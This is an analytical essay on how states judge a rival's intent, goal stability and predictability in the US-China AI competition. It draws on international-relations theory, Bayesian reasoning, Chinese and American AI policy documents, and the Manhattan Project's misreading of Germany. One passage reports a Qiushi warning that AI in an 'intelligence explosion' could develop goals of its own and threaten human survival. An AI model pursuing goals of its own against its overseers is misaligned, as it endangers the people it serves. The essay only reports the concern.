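# Assessing a rival state's intent, goal stability and predictability in an AI arms race

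## What intent, goal stability and predictability mean, and why they matter in an AI race

Assessing a rival state's intent means estimating, from incomplete evidence, what its government aims to do, whether those aims will last, and how it will act under pressure. Intelligence services, diplomats and military planners make these assessments, and leaders use them to decide on weapons, alliances and treaties. Scholars of international relations have disputed for decades how well anyone can do this, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made the dispute more pressing. The United States and China each worry about what the other would do with more capable AI systems, which gives each a reason to hurry its own work. This is usually called an AI arms race, although much of the racing happens inside private companies.

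### Four terms

*Capability* is what a state can do, now or soon. *Intent* is what a state aims to do with its capabilities, under which conditions and at what risk. *Goal stability* is how likely a state's aims are to stay the same over a stated period, through changes in its leadership and power. *Predictability* is how accurately an observer can forecast what a state will do in a given situation.

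Intent, goal stability and predictability can vary independently. Suppose state A has claimed a neighbour's island for fifty years, under five leaders, and lands troops whenever the neighbour's fleet sails away. Its aims are hostile and fixed, but its conduct is so predictable that the neighbour can keep the peace by keeping the fleet at home. State B wants nothing from other states, but its policy depends on one ailing president whose likely successor wants the island. Its intent is mild but its goal stability is low, so the neighbour would do well to sign a treaty soon. State C has held the same modest aims for decades, but its army and foreign ministry rarely consult each other. Even an observer who knew C's aims exactly would struggle to forecast its conduct, since it might respond to a collision at sea with an apology or a missile.

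Circumstances can also lead a state to do something other than what it wants. Ratner (2011) argued that American forecasts of China relied too much on its present intentions and too little on how its security environment would constrain its leaders. Scobell and He (2026) likewise want Washington to understand China's intentions together with the capabilities behind them.

A current dispute over China shows why the wording of these definitions matters. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan used 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping to challenge the common view of China as a rising hegemon eager to replace the United States. The Pekingnology newsletter post *What Does China Want?* presents their work. Critics replied in the *Correspondence* by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026). One objection is that, even if Beijing's goals have not changed, its operational tempo and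 tolerance of risk have risen with its capabilities. If that is right, China's intent has changed even though its goals are stable, because intent includes the risk a state will run.

### The security dilemma and two ways to misjudge a rival

A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Suppose one government, afraid of falling behind, buys AI tools for its armed forces. A second government cannot tell whether the purchase is for defence or attack, so it buys more of its own. The first takes this as proof that it was right to worry, even though neither wanted a fight. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains that this process depends on uncertainty, because if each side knew the other to be benign, both could cooperate without fear of exploitation.

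An analyst can mistake a fearful state for an aggressor, or an aggressor for a fearful state. The first error leads to threats and armament, which frighten the state further and feed a spiral of fear and armament. The second leads to concessions, which weaken deterrence, the prospect of losses that keeps a state from attacking. The standard example of the second error is Britain and France's misreading of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Guarding against one error makes the other worse, so neither threats nor concessions are safe for a government that is unsure which kind of rival it faces.

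Analysts give both warnings about China. Griffith University's *Half right, all wrong* describes China as a powerful state that sees itself as vulnerable. It argues that observers too readily take China's military build-up around Taiwan as proof of an imminent invasion, when Beijing has long preferred economic incentives and pressure short of war. The critics of Kang, Wong and Chan point to China's open clashes with its neighbours and say that many governments in the region are no longer sanguine. Scobell and He add that major powers seldom see things from each other's point of view. They think both China and the United States have this "empathy deficit", and that China's is worse.

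### What is different about AI

Firms lead AI development, so a foreign analyst has to judge the aims of companies as well as those of a government, and how closely the two are tied. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the US government has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, for military uses of AI. They add that the actual ties may matter less than the ties a rival believes exist. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly took the company's success as a sign of American state power.

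The technology also has both civil and military uses, so an observer can infer little about a rival's intentions from a new data centre or a better model, whereas a missile silo has one purpose. Progress is fast, and Patell and Guest cite the possibility that a small initial lead could compound into a large one. A judgement of the rival made when the two states were roughly equal would then soon be out of date.

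Some people expect the lead to become a *decisive strategic advantage*, one so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals at little risk and keep that position. In the accounts that Patell and Guest collect, AI systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks would lead to new weapons, devastating cyber-attacks and perhaps the end of nuclear deterrence as it now works. Researchers dispute whether any of this is possible. The capabilities are speculative, and the holder would have to meet a set of demanding technical conditions all at once to push the expected harm from a rival's retaliation below disastrous levels. Coates, whose definition Patell and Guest adopt, thinks even sole possession of such AI would be unlikely to bring a decisive advantage.

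The belief alone could lead to *preventive war*, an attack that a state makes now because it expects the rival to be stronger and dangerous later. A government that expects to be at a rival's mercy in five years may prefer a bad war today, even without a present quarrel. Patell and Guest break the fear into three parts: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. To use invented numbers, the rival might put the first at 40%, the second at 50% if the first holds, and the third at 30% if both hold. The chance of all three is then 6%. If American reassurance halves the last figure, that chance falls to 3% with no change in the technology. That is the practical case for *restraint*, a commitment not to use an AI advantage to threaten a rival's survival.

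Nobody has settled how likely preventive war is. Among published views, Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed the deterrence plan MAIM, at the high end and Burdette and co-authors at the low end.

### How evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising a belief when evidence comes in. In odds form it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

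The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose an American analyst is weighing two hypotheses about China's AI programme, "restrained" and "aggressive". She starts by giving "restrained" one chance in three, or odds of 1 to 2. China then gives up a military AI project and lets outsiders confirm it. She judges that a restrained government would do this with probability 60% and an aggressive one with probability 20%, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become ½ × 3 = 3/2, or a 60% chance of restraint. If China had only made a speech about peaceful AI, she might have put the probabilities at 90% and 80%, because aggressive governments make such speeches too. The ratio would then be 1.125,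 and her estimate would rise only from 33% to 36%.

The hard part is estimating the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. China's military build-up around Taiwan is probable if Beijing plans to invade, but also if it wants to apply pressure without a war, so the build-up helps distinguish these plans much less than its size might suggest. A Chinese analyst has the same trouble interpreting American military contracts for AI.

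### Can anyone know a great power's intentions?

Bayes' rule is useful only if some evidence has a likelihood ratio well away from 1. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato doubts that much of it does. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its plans. He set out the argument step by step in a 2015 *International Security* policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. He defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, these plans are private to a handful of people, who can lie about them.

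Rosato argues that indirect evidence of intentions is no more reliable. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony. Even knowing a state's goal would reveal little about its intentions, because a state that seeks only security may decide to get it by destroying its rivals. Behaviour is also a poor guide, because states rarely disarm enough to prove anything and need a mix of offensive and defensive weapons whatever their intentions. An aggressor has reason to look peaceful, and a peaceful state may have reason to look aggressive. Intentions can also change as new leaders take over, existing leaders reconsider, and shifts in power or technology prompt both to revise their plans. Rosato concludes that Washington and Beijing can do little to reassure each other and are headed for intense competition if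 China completes its rise.

One of his supporting claims is too strong. He writes that the major security institutions, including the United Nations, have not required states to renounce force explicitly, yet Article 2(4) of the UN Charter obliges members to refrain from the threat or use of force. His other point about institutions, that powerful states break the rules and nobody can make them stop, is harder to rebut.

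Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015), published in the same journal. As Yoder and Haynes summarise it, Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have long argued mainly that a state can act well without being certain of a rival's intent. Glaser holds that an unsure state may run less risk by trying cooperation than by making a hostile spiral inevitable. Kydd argues that benign and hostile states lose equally when someone exploits their cooperation, but only the hostile state gives up a gain by failing to exploit others, so the benign state is always a little more willing to cooperate. There must then be stakes small enough for a benign state to risk but large enough that a hostile state would rather seize them. By starting with those stakes, two benign states can recognise each other, however suspicious they were at first.

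The certainty a state needs before cooperating with a rival depends on the payoffs. In the final round of Yoder and Haynes's laboratory version of Kydd's game, a benign player earns $1 if both players cooperate, $0.67 for defecting against a cooperator, $0.33 if both defect, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. If *p* is the probability that the other player will cooperate, cooperating is worth *p* and defecting is worth 0.67*p* + 0.33(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. A player who starts with a one-in-three belief that the other is benign therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio just above 2, provided that a benign partner will cooperate. If a player instead loses ten times as much from being exploited as it gains from successful cooperation, the threshold rises to 10/11, about 91%, and the player needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20.

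So the two camps are partly answering different questions. Rosato demands more confidence than a state needs for a fisheries deal or a limit on one class of weapon. But when its survival is at stake, as it would be if a rival gained a decisive strategic advantage, a state needs something close to certainty. Kydd's remedy is to begin with smaller stakes, but this may work less well with AI. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state might cooperate through every small step if the prize for waiting were dominance.

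People also learn less than they could. Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University. Each player knew only the chance that the partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds) and played a first round at varying stakes before the final one. As Kydd predicted, cooperating at higher stakes was stronger evidence that a player was benign. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative opening moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Yet even with high initial trust and well-chosen stakes, pairs of benign players ended in cooperation at most 54% of the time. With low initial trust, they failed 60 to 80% of the time at middling stakes. The pessimists among them also judged their partners less accurately. Where opening with cooperation was the rational choice, benign players who defected instead later guessed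 their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated.

That result undercuts Rosato's claim that uncertainty by itself leads to competition, because it shows that worst-case thinking is a habit of some people, not a logical necessity. It also contradicts Kydd's hope that initial mistrust need not matter. Students playing for a dollar are a weak stand-in for cabinets, and their task was easier in one respect, since they knew the payoffs and knew that there were exactly two types of player.

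The historical evidence supports Rosato better, though less than he claims. His 2021 book examines five cases in which optimists see great powers trusting each other, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. Irfan (2023), in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, reports Rosato's finding that the governments stayed acutely uncertain throughout. But Irfan also notes that, in Rosato's account, Britain stopped competing with the United States because it lacked the resources to compete everywhere. A rivalry can evidently subside while doubts about intent remain. Irfan adds that intentions belong to individual minds, and that Rosato does not make clear how the intentions of a few leaders add up to the intention of a state.

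There is also a competing view to Rosato's argument from secrecy. In a roundtable on Robert Trager's book *Diplomacy* held by ISSF, a security studies forum, Todd Hall singled out Trager's finding that private talks between governments, which many theorists had dismissed as worthless, can convey meaningful information about intentions.

Rosato's argument from the future is his strongest, and AI strengthens it, because leaders who have never held overwhelming power cannot predict very reliably what they would do with it. Patell and Guest offer a partial answer. A rival that expects to catch up, or to find another source of strength, needs enough confidence in American restraint only for the years in which it is behind, which is a shorter forecast than the one Rosato thinks impossible.

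## Setting out competing accounts of what a rival wants from AI

A forecast covering a few years is easier than one covering a generation, but the analyst still has to know what she is forecasting. "What does China want from AI?" is too loose a question for evidence to settle, because almost any speech or purchase fits some answer to it. It becomes manageable when she splits it into four:

- *Aim.* What is the government trying to have or do, and what would it give up to get it?
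- *Deadline.* By when does it want this, and what will it do if it misses the date?
- *Risk accepted.* How much expense, unrest, loss of control over the technology or danger of war will it bear?
- *Change of course.* Which events would make it speed up, slow down or want something else?

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) answered all four questions about Taiwan in its *Annual Threat Assessment*, a public report to Congress on foreign threats. The agencies judge that Beijing wants unification and would prefer to achieve it without force. They see no fixed timeline and no current plan to invade in 2027, though China publicly ties unification to a "national rejuvenation" due by 2049. They also say that Chinese officials know a landing could well fail, and that before using force Beijing would weigh its army's readiness, politics in Taiwan and the chance of American intervention.

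The agencies were much briefer on AI, writing that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". This aim has a deadline, but "leader" could mean the best models, the most users or the biggest industry, and the agencies did not say what China would risk for it or what would change its mind. They had already described a Chinese strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 in 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The date matches a plan that China published in 2017, and the agencies cite no other source in public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agencies know more about China's AI aims than is publicly available.

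### Four accounts of China's aims

To learn from evidence, an analyst needs several complete accounts of what a rival wants from AI, each predicting different things. Four such accounts of China are current. Two of them depend on the concepts of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far surpasses them.

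| Account | Aim and deadline | Risk accepted | What would change its course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to superintelligence | Get there before the United States and use the lead to dominate | High: huge spending on a few training runs, and haste with systems nobody fully controls | Signs that the race is lost, or that bigger models have stopped improving |
| Diffusion with military use | Spread AI through industry, services, government and the army by set dates | Moderate: lost jobs and wasted investment | Signs that having the best model brings power that wide use does not |
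| Close follower | Stay a few months behind the leader at a fraction of the cost, with no date of its own | Low while the gap is steady | A widening gap, or a leader that cuts off access to its models and chips |
| Regime security | Keep the Communist Party in control indefinitely | Low for anything that loosens control, even at a cost to growth | Unrest at home, or a foreign lead that itself endangers the Party |

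These accounts overlap, since a government can want both widespread automation and a politically quiet population. They differ most where the aims conflict. If chips are scarce, for example, a government racing to build the most advanced AI puts them into one giant training run, while a government focused on spreading AI through the economy shares them among thousands of firms.

### What the plans contain

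The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, issued by China's State Council in 2017, called for China to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Parts of the plan fit each of the four accounts. It refers to a first-mover advantage and to occupying the "commanding heights" of the technology, which fits the race account. It calls for AI in factories, hospitals, farms and national defence, which fits the diffusion account. It acknowledges that China lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips, as the follower account would lead us to expect. It also values AI that could track shifts in group psychology and help keep society stable, which fits the social control account. Because we would expect such a plan under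 any of the four accounts, it should hardly change anyone's belief in any of them.

Later plans favour diffusion more clearly. In August 2025 the State Council, in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, told ministries and local governments to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its main target is for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A government intent on superintelligence would be unlikely to measure progress this way. But the council also asked for breakthroughs in ultra-large computing clusters, which a race to superintelligence would require, and for AI in policing and national security.

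The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030, gave the race account new support by calling for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, notes that the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023. Concordia reads the phrase as cautious, with no near date and no commitment to one method. It adds that the Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence" and need not carry the English connotations. The plan otherwise moves towards practical use, whereas the previous one treated AI mainly as frontier science. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the plan also gives priority to the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with autonomous systems and AI.

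China's 15th Five-Year Plan is more combative in its tone than in its targets. In DigiChina's forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute points to its phrases about storming fortified positions and winning the strategic initiative. He also finds the plan strikingly similar to the American one, since both governments treat AI as vital to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and spread.

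### Money, chips and statements

Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to raise output across the economy, and that AGI is not their goal. Spending also seems to count heavily against a Chinese race to superintelligence. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, plans to spend just over $53 billion in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. In his *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the political scientist Colin Kahl puts America's share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70% and China's at around 10%.

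China's low spending on giant training runs is weaker evidence for the diffusion account than it looks, because a government that wanted superintelligence but could not buy the chips would also spend little on such runs. Chan himself credits China's path partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to its firms' lack of chips and capital. Only a change in chip supply can separate the two explanations. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip from the American firm Nvidia. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by six specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire estimated that the decision could advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years in 2026. If such chips arrive in quantity, using them mostly for a few enormous training runs would support the race account, while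 using them to serve customers would support the diffusion account.

China's drive to make its own chips is less useful as evidence because all four accounts predict it. Racers, followers, factory owners and censors all need chips that Washington cannot withhold. Chan compares the drive to the Manhattan Project and reports that domestic chips took 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chan adds that American export controls made the effort urgent.

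The follower account explains a good deal about Chinese laboratories, which have concentrated on getting more out of limited hardware. American firms accuse several of them of large-scale *distillation*, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan takes the accusations seriously but thinks distillation brings limited gains and that Chinese laboratories have made real advances of their own. He puts their best models several months or more behind the American frontier.

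It is much less clear that Beijing wants to stay behind. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. That month Dario Amodei, head of the American firm Anthropic, proposed a worldwide slowdown at the frontier. The Greek news site enikos.gr's *Κίνα* reports that Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the *Guardian* that Beijing saw such calls as an attempt to lock in the American lead. A government content with second place would have found a slowdown attractive, because it could have kept that place safely and at little expense. So following looks more like China's present position than its aim.

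Nearly every official text expresses concern for the regime. In the article that Mint reports, Chen listed threats to Party rule among the dangers of AI, and Xi Jinping said in July that AI must always stay under human control. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials as intent on domestic uses that they can monitor and steer. This concern could give the Party reason to avoid building a system that might escape its control, but also reason to build a superintelligence first if it thinks an American one could bring it down.

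In November 2026 the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), relays the China scholar Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. The journal did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may think the article reflects only the journal's own view and not a change in policy.

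### Where analysts disagree

Others strongly disagree with Chan's reading. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China is a revisionist state, one that wants to overturn the present international order, and that AI is a means to the power it needs to do so. They cite China's record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while evading the obligations, its military investment, and what they call its planning for an invasion of Taiwan.

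Even if they are right about all of this, we still would not know which of the four accounts is true. Revisionism concerns what Beijing would do with power, and a revisionist state could seek that power by pursuing superintelligence or by trying to outproduce its rivals with robots and cheap open models. Their evidence on Taiwan also needs care, because armies plan for many wars that their governments do not intend to start.

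Kahl thinks the competition is splitting into separate contests over models, computing power, world standards and the use of AI in machines, so that each country may lead in some of them. He calls the likely result an asymmetric bipolarity. If he is right, a race to superintelligence is a poor strategy for either government. But Beijing could misjudge the competition and act on that mistaken view, so his article is better evidence about what China would be wise to do than about what it wants.

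On the public record, diffusion with military use best describes what the central government is doing, and regime security limits how it does so. The race account has the least support, but Beijing would also have the most reason to hide evidence for it, and the signs in its favour have grown since March 2026. An analyst might reasonably rank it last and still spend most of her collection effort on it, because it would be the most dangerous to miss.

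### How Washington looks from Beijing

A Chinese analyst asking the same questions about the United States would find plenty to alarm her, including statements more explicit than anything in China's published plans. *The Real AI Race*, by Kahl and Jim Mitre, cites Trump's 2025 order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House called its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Chorzempa quotes the plan's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

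There are at least four accounts of what Washington wants from AI. It may want superintelligence in order to dominate. It may mainly want to hold China back. It may want the world to buy American technology. Or its officials may talk about a race chiefly to win arguments at home.

Official language supports the first account, but the commission can only advise, and private firms still build the leading models. Export controls support the second, and the Intelligence Community reports that Beijing has long seen a coordinated American effort to contain China and undermine Party rule. The H200 decision fits poorly with that account but well with the commercial one, since Kahl attributes it to a belief that sales would earn revenue and entrench American standards. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need to win the race as a reason for selling advanced chips to the United Arab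 Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

There is also a good case for the domestic account. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that Trump began by rescinding safety reporting rules for AI companies, and that the White House's Action Plan called for removing barriers to innovation. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* suggests that firms have their own reasons to describe Chinese AI as a mortal threat, including a wish to keep regulators away. American hawks find the plan too soft. Dodge and Hochberg complain that it mentions China only twice and lacks geopolitical perspective. But its title, *Winning the Race*, would give a very different impression to a reader in Beijing who read no further.

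The language can still do harm. Chinese officials cannot know which account is right either, and they would be rash to assume that a government that talks of dominance does not mean it.

### Assuming that the rival thinks as you do

Intelligence analysts use the term *mirror-imaging* for the error of filling gaps in the evidence with what one's own government would do. Many American policymakers believe that larger and larger models will lead to AGI and that whoever gets there first will win, so they read an interest in AGI into any large Chinese investment. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) says that Washington is still arguing over Beijing's aims on AGI, while its own technology policy rests heavily on a race to get there.

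Chinese analysts can make the same mistake. An official who has spent her career in a system of five-year plans may look for a plan behind American conduct and see the chip controls, the companies' investment and the speeches about dominance as parts of it, when different people produced them for different reasons.

The opposite mistake is to exaggerate how different the rival is. Chorzempa's comparison of the American and Chinese plans shows how much is left out of the popular contrast between an America chasing AGI and a China spreading practical tools. Analysts can check an account of the rival by looking for decisions that their own government would not have made. An account that includes none probably describes the analyst's own side. The Chinese devices target is one such decision, since the American plan relies mainly on deregulation to encourage adoption.

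### Treating firms and the state as one actor

The strongest Chinese statements about advanced AI come from companies. Chan says DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist regards self-improving AI as a very plain idea. An analyst who treats these remarks as the Chinese state's views will think the race account has much more support than it does.

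Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, record that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the state set its targets in 2017. Adam Segal describes private companies as the main drivers of China's AI economy and warns that there is no single story of AI development in China. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents who wrote for the DigiChina forum, finds that the new Five-Year Plan gives leading firms more freedom to choose their technical routes, partly because state-funded researchers have been poor at turning discoveries into products.

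The Chinese government sometimes pushes firms hard and sometimes leaves them alone. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) reported that Chinese leaders had pressed laboratories to use domestic hardware but had not put the same pressure on their training methods, including distillation. Distillation is therefore good evidence of what Chinese firms want and what Beijing tolerates, but poor evidence that Beijing ordered it.

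The reverse mistake, which Chinese military researchers made over AlphaGo, could do more damage. It was an easy one to make in September 2026, when Amodei proposed his slowdown while also arguing that democracies should keep as much of their lead as possible and that chip restrictions should continue. In the same period, enikos.gr reports, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a fraud. The simpler explanation is that a company and a president disagreed in public, but anyone who read their statements as coming from one actor could see a trick, with America urging restraint on others while speeding ahead itself. China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's proposal by condemning fear-mongering, confrontation and unfair competition.

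Analysts can also separate firms from the state too sharply. Both governments can give their companies orders in an emergency, or take what they have built. A state that never sought superintelligence might acquire it because one of its firms succeeded, and the state's aims could then change within weeks. So for each piece of evidence about a company, the analyst should ask who made the decision, whether the government knew, and whether it could take over the result.

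### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which the review commission held up as a model, began as a race against Germany, though Germany had barely entered it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Leo Szilard and other physicists who had fled Hitler knew how able their former colleagues were. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, and from 1940 it controlled the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful for reactors.

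General Leslie Groves commanded the American atomic bomb project after the US Army took charge of it in 1942. He explained in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* that, without positive knowledge to the contrary, he had to assume Germany's best scientists were building a bomb with the full backing of their government and industry.

Early in 1942 the German army had already concluded that a bomb would not arrive in time to affect the war, and it handed the research back to civilians. In June Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and did not press him for a crash programme. A modest reactor project continued, with perhaps a hundred scientists scattered among competing institutes. The American project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion.

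Before the invasion of Europe, there were hints that Germany had no big atomic programme. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working in Britain, went through the lecture lists that German universities still published and found most physicists in their usual posts, teaching their usual courses. By early 1944 British intelligence largely believed that no big programme existed. Groves wanted proof and had organised a mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies and find it. Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash commanded the mission, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit led its scientists.

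In Strasbourg in November 1944, the Alsos mission found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. Goudsmit concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The following April, the mission dismantled the last German experimental reactor, which was in a cave at Haigerloch and had never sustained a chain reaction.

The Allies had made both errors. They took the talent of German physicists as a sign of what the German government wanted, and they assumed that officials in Berlin would judge the bomb's prospects as officials in Washington had. The decision to start building a bomb was still defensible, because in 1942 nobody could rule out a German one, and even a small chance of Hitler having the only bomb justified a large effort to guard against it.

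Almost nothing happened after Strasbourg, and that is harder to defend. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project only from fear of a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, and hardly anyone followed him. In his book *Alsos*, Goudsmit recalls telling an army officer it was wonderful that the Americans would not now have to use their bomb. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it. By then the target had already shifted to Japan. The committee overseeing the project had discussed striking a Japanese fleet as early as May 1943, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. American leaders had spent years asking what Germany would do, but they seem never to have settled what they would do if there was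 no German bomb.

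## Choosing indicators of intent and weighing them

Rudolf Peierls could learn something about the German bomb from university lecture lists because nobody in Berlin had compiled them with British intelligence in mind. *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains more generally why such evidence is valuable. According to a profile of him, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated *signals*, which a government can easily send whatever it intends, from *indices*, which are very hard to fake or are inherent in what the government is. A ministry's announcement that its new data centre will serve hospitals is a signal. The electricity the data centre draws is closer to an index, because the machines cannot run without it.

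An index of intent is only as reliable as the theory linking it to intent. For example, some analysts treat riots in a rival's cities as an index of coming aggression because they believe leaders start quarrels abroad to distract people from trouble at home. Analysts who reject that theory have no reason to infer aggression from the riots.

An index can also stop working once the rival knows someone is watching it. In 1944 the Germans judged where the Allies would land partly from where their armies were gathering, so the Allies invented an army in south-east England, with dummy landing craft and false radio traffic, to suggest a landing near Calais. Germany could have faked its lecture lists with much less effort.

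### Words

Theorists of international relations usually advise analysts to ignore *cheap talk*, meaning statements the speaker loses nothing by making. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) explains why private talks can still be informative. A threat over one issue can damage the whole relationship between two states, so a state that cares little about the issue has a reason not to bluff. If Beijing privately warned Washington that it would not tolerate a certain AI project, it would put trade talks and much else at risk, so it would probably keep quiet if it did not much mind the project.

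Bick and Potter (2026) argue in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* that American intelligence should give more weight to what leaders say in public. They concede that discounting such statements was often defensible, but they think that leaders now face weaker institutions and hold more personal power, and that their words increasingly work as commitments to the supporters they need. Vladimir Putin set out his grievances in Munich in 2007 and wrote an essay in 2021 on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians. The essay alarmed American analysts but did not convince them that he was about to invade Ukraine. In the 2010s, many analysts likewise dismissed Chinese leaders' calls for self-reliance in semiconductors and AI because they assumed that China would not bear the cost. China accepted "good-enough" production standards and went on to make its own 7-nanometre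 chips.

Bick and Potter limit the claim to long-term aims. Leaders often lie about timing and means, as Putin did when he told the German chancellor, days before invading Ukraine, that he would pull back troops.

Estimating the likelihood ratio for a leader's statement requires cases in which leaders did not do what they said, as well as cases in which they did. In November 1958, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He also boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages when the Soviet Union had hardly any that could reach the United States. An aim that a leader repeats for years to his own party therefore deserves much more weight than a deadline or a claim of strength. By that standard, Xi Jinping's long insistence on self-reliance in chips is better evidence of his aims than the single phrase about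 AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan.

### Capabilities, past behaviour and secrets

Weapons, chips and budgets are harder to fake than words. They also show what a government was willing to make sacrifices for. But because of the security dilemma, they are a much better guide to what a state can do than to what it wants.

Past behaviour is a good guide to the risks a government will run because it shows what the government chose when the choice had consequences, but it goes out of date. Bick and Potter think that Putin's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and his intervention in Syria in 2015 surprised American officials partly because the officials relied too much on precedent.

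Secret information, such as intercepted messages or reports from spies, comes closest to direct evidence of a plan. In the autumn of 2021, American agencies correctly expected a large-scale attack on Ukraine, but only after obtaining specific intelligence on Moscow's plans. Such evidence is scarce, and a spy may be lying. Rosato's objection still applies, because no document records what leaders will decide about power they do not yet have. Leaders also tend to trust their private impressions of the rival leaders they meet.

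### What leaders and agencies look at

Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked which kinds of evidence governments really use. She went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British judgements of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, the Carter administration's judgements of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and those of Reagan's second administration from 1985 to 1988. She tested three explanations against them:

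- Under the *capabilities thesis*, observers infer a rival's intentions from the size and growth of its forces. Charles Glaser, for example, argues that a build-up can persuade others that a state wants more than security.
- Under the *behaviour thesis*, they infer them from costly acts, such as joining or leaving a binding institution, sending troops abroad or signing an arms control treaty.
- Under her own *selective attention thesis*, leaders notice what fits their expectations and what is vivid, meaning personal, concrete and emotionally engaging, while intelligence agencies notice what they are equipped to measure.

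According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, her later book also tested military doctrine as a source of inferences and found that doctrine explained the differences between leaders and agencies no better.

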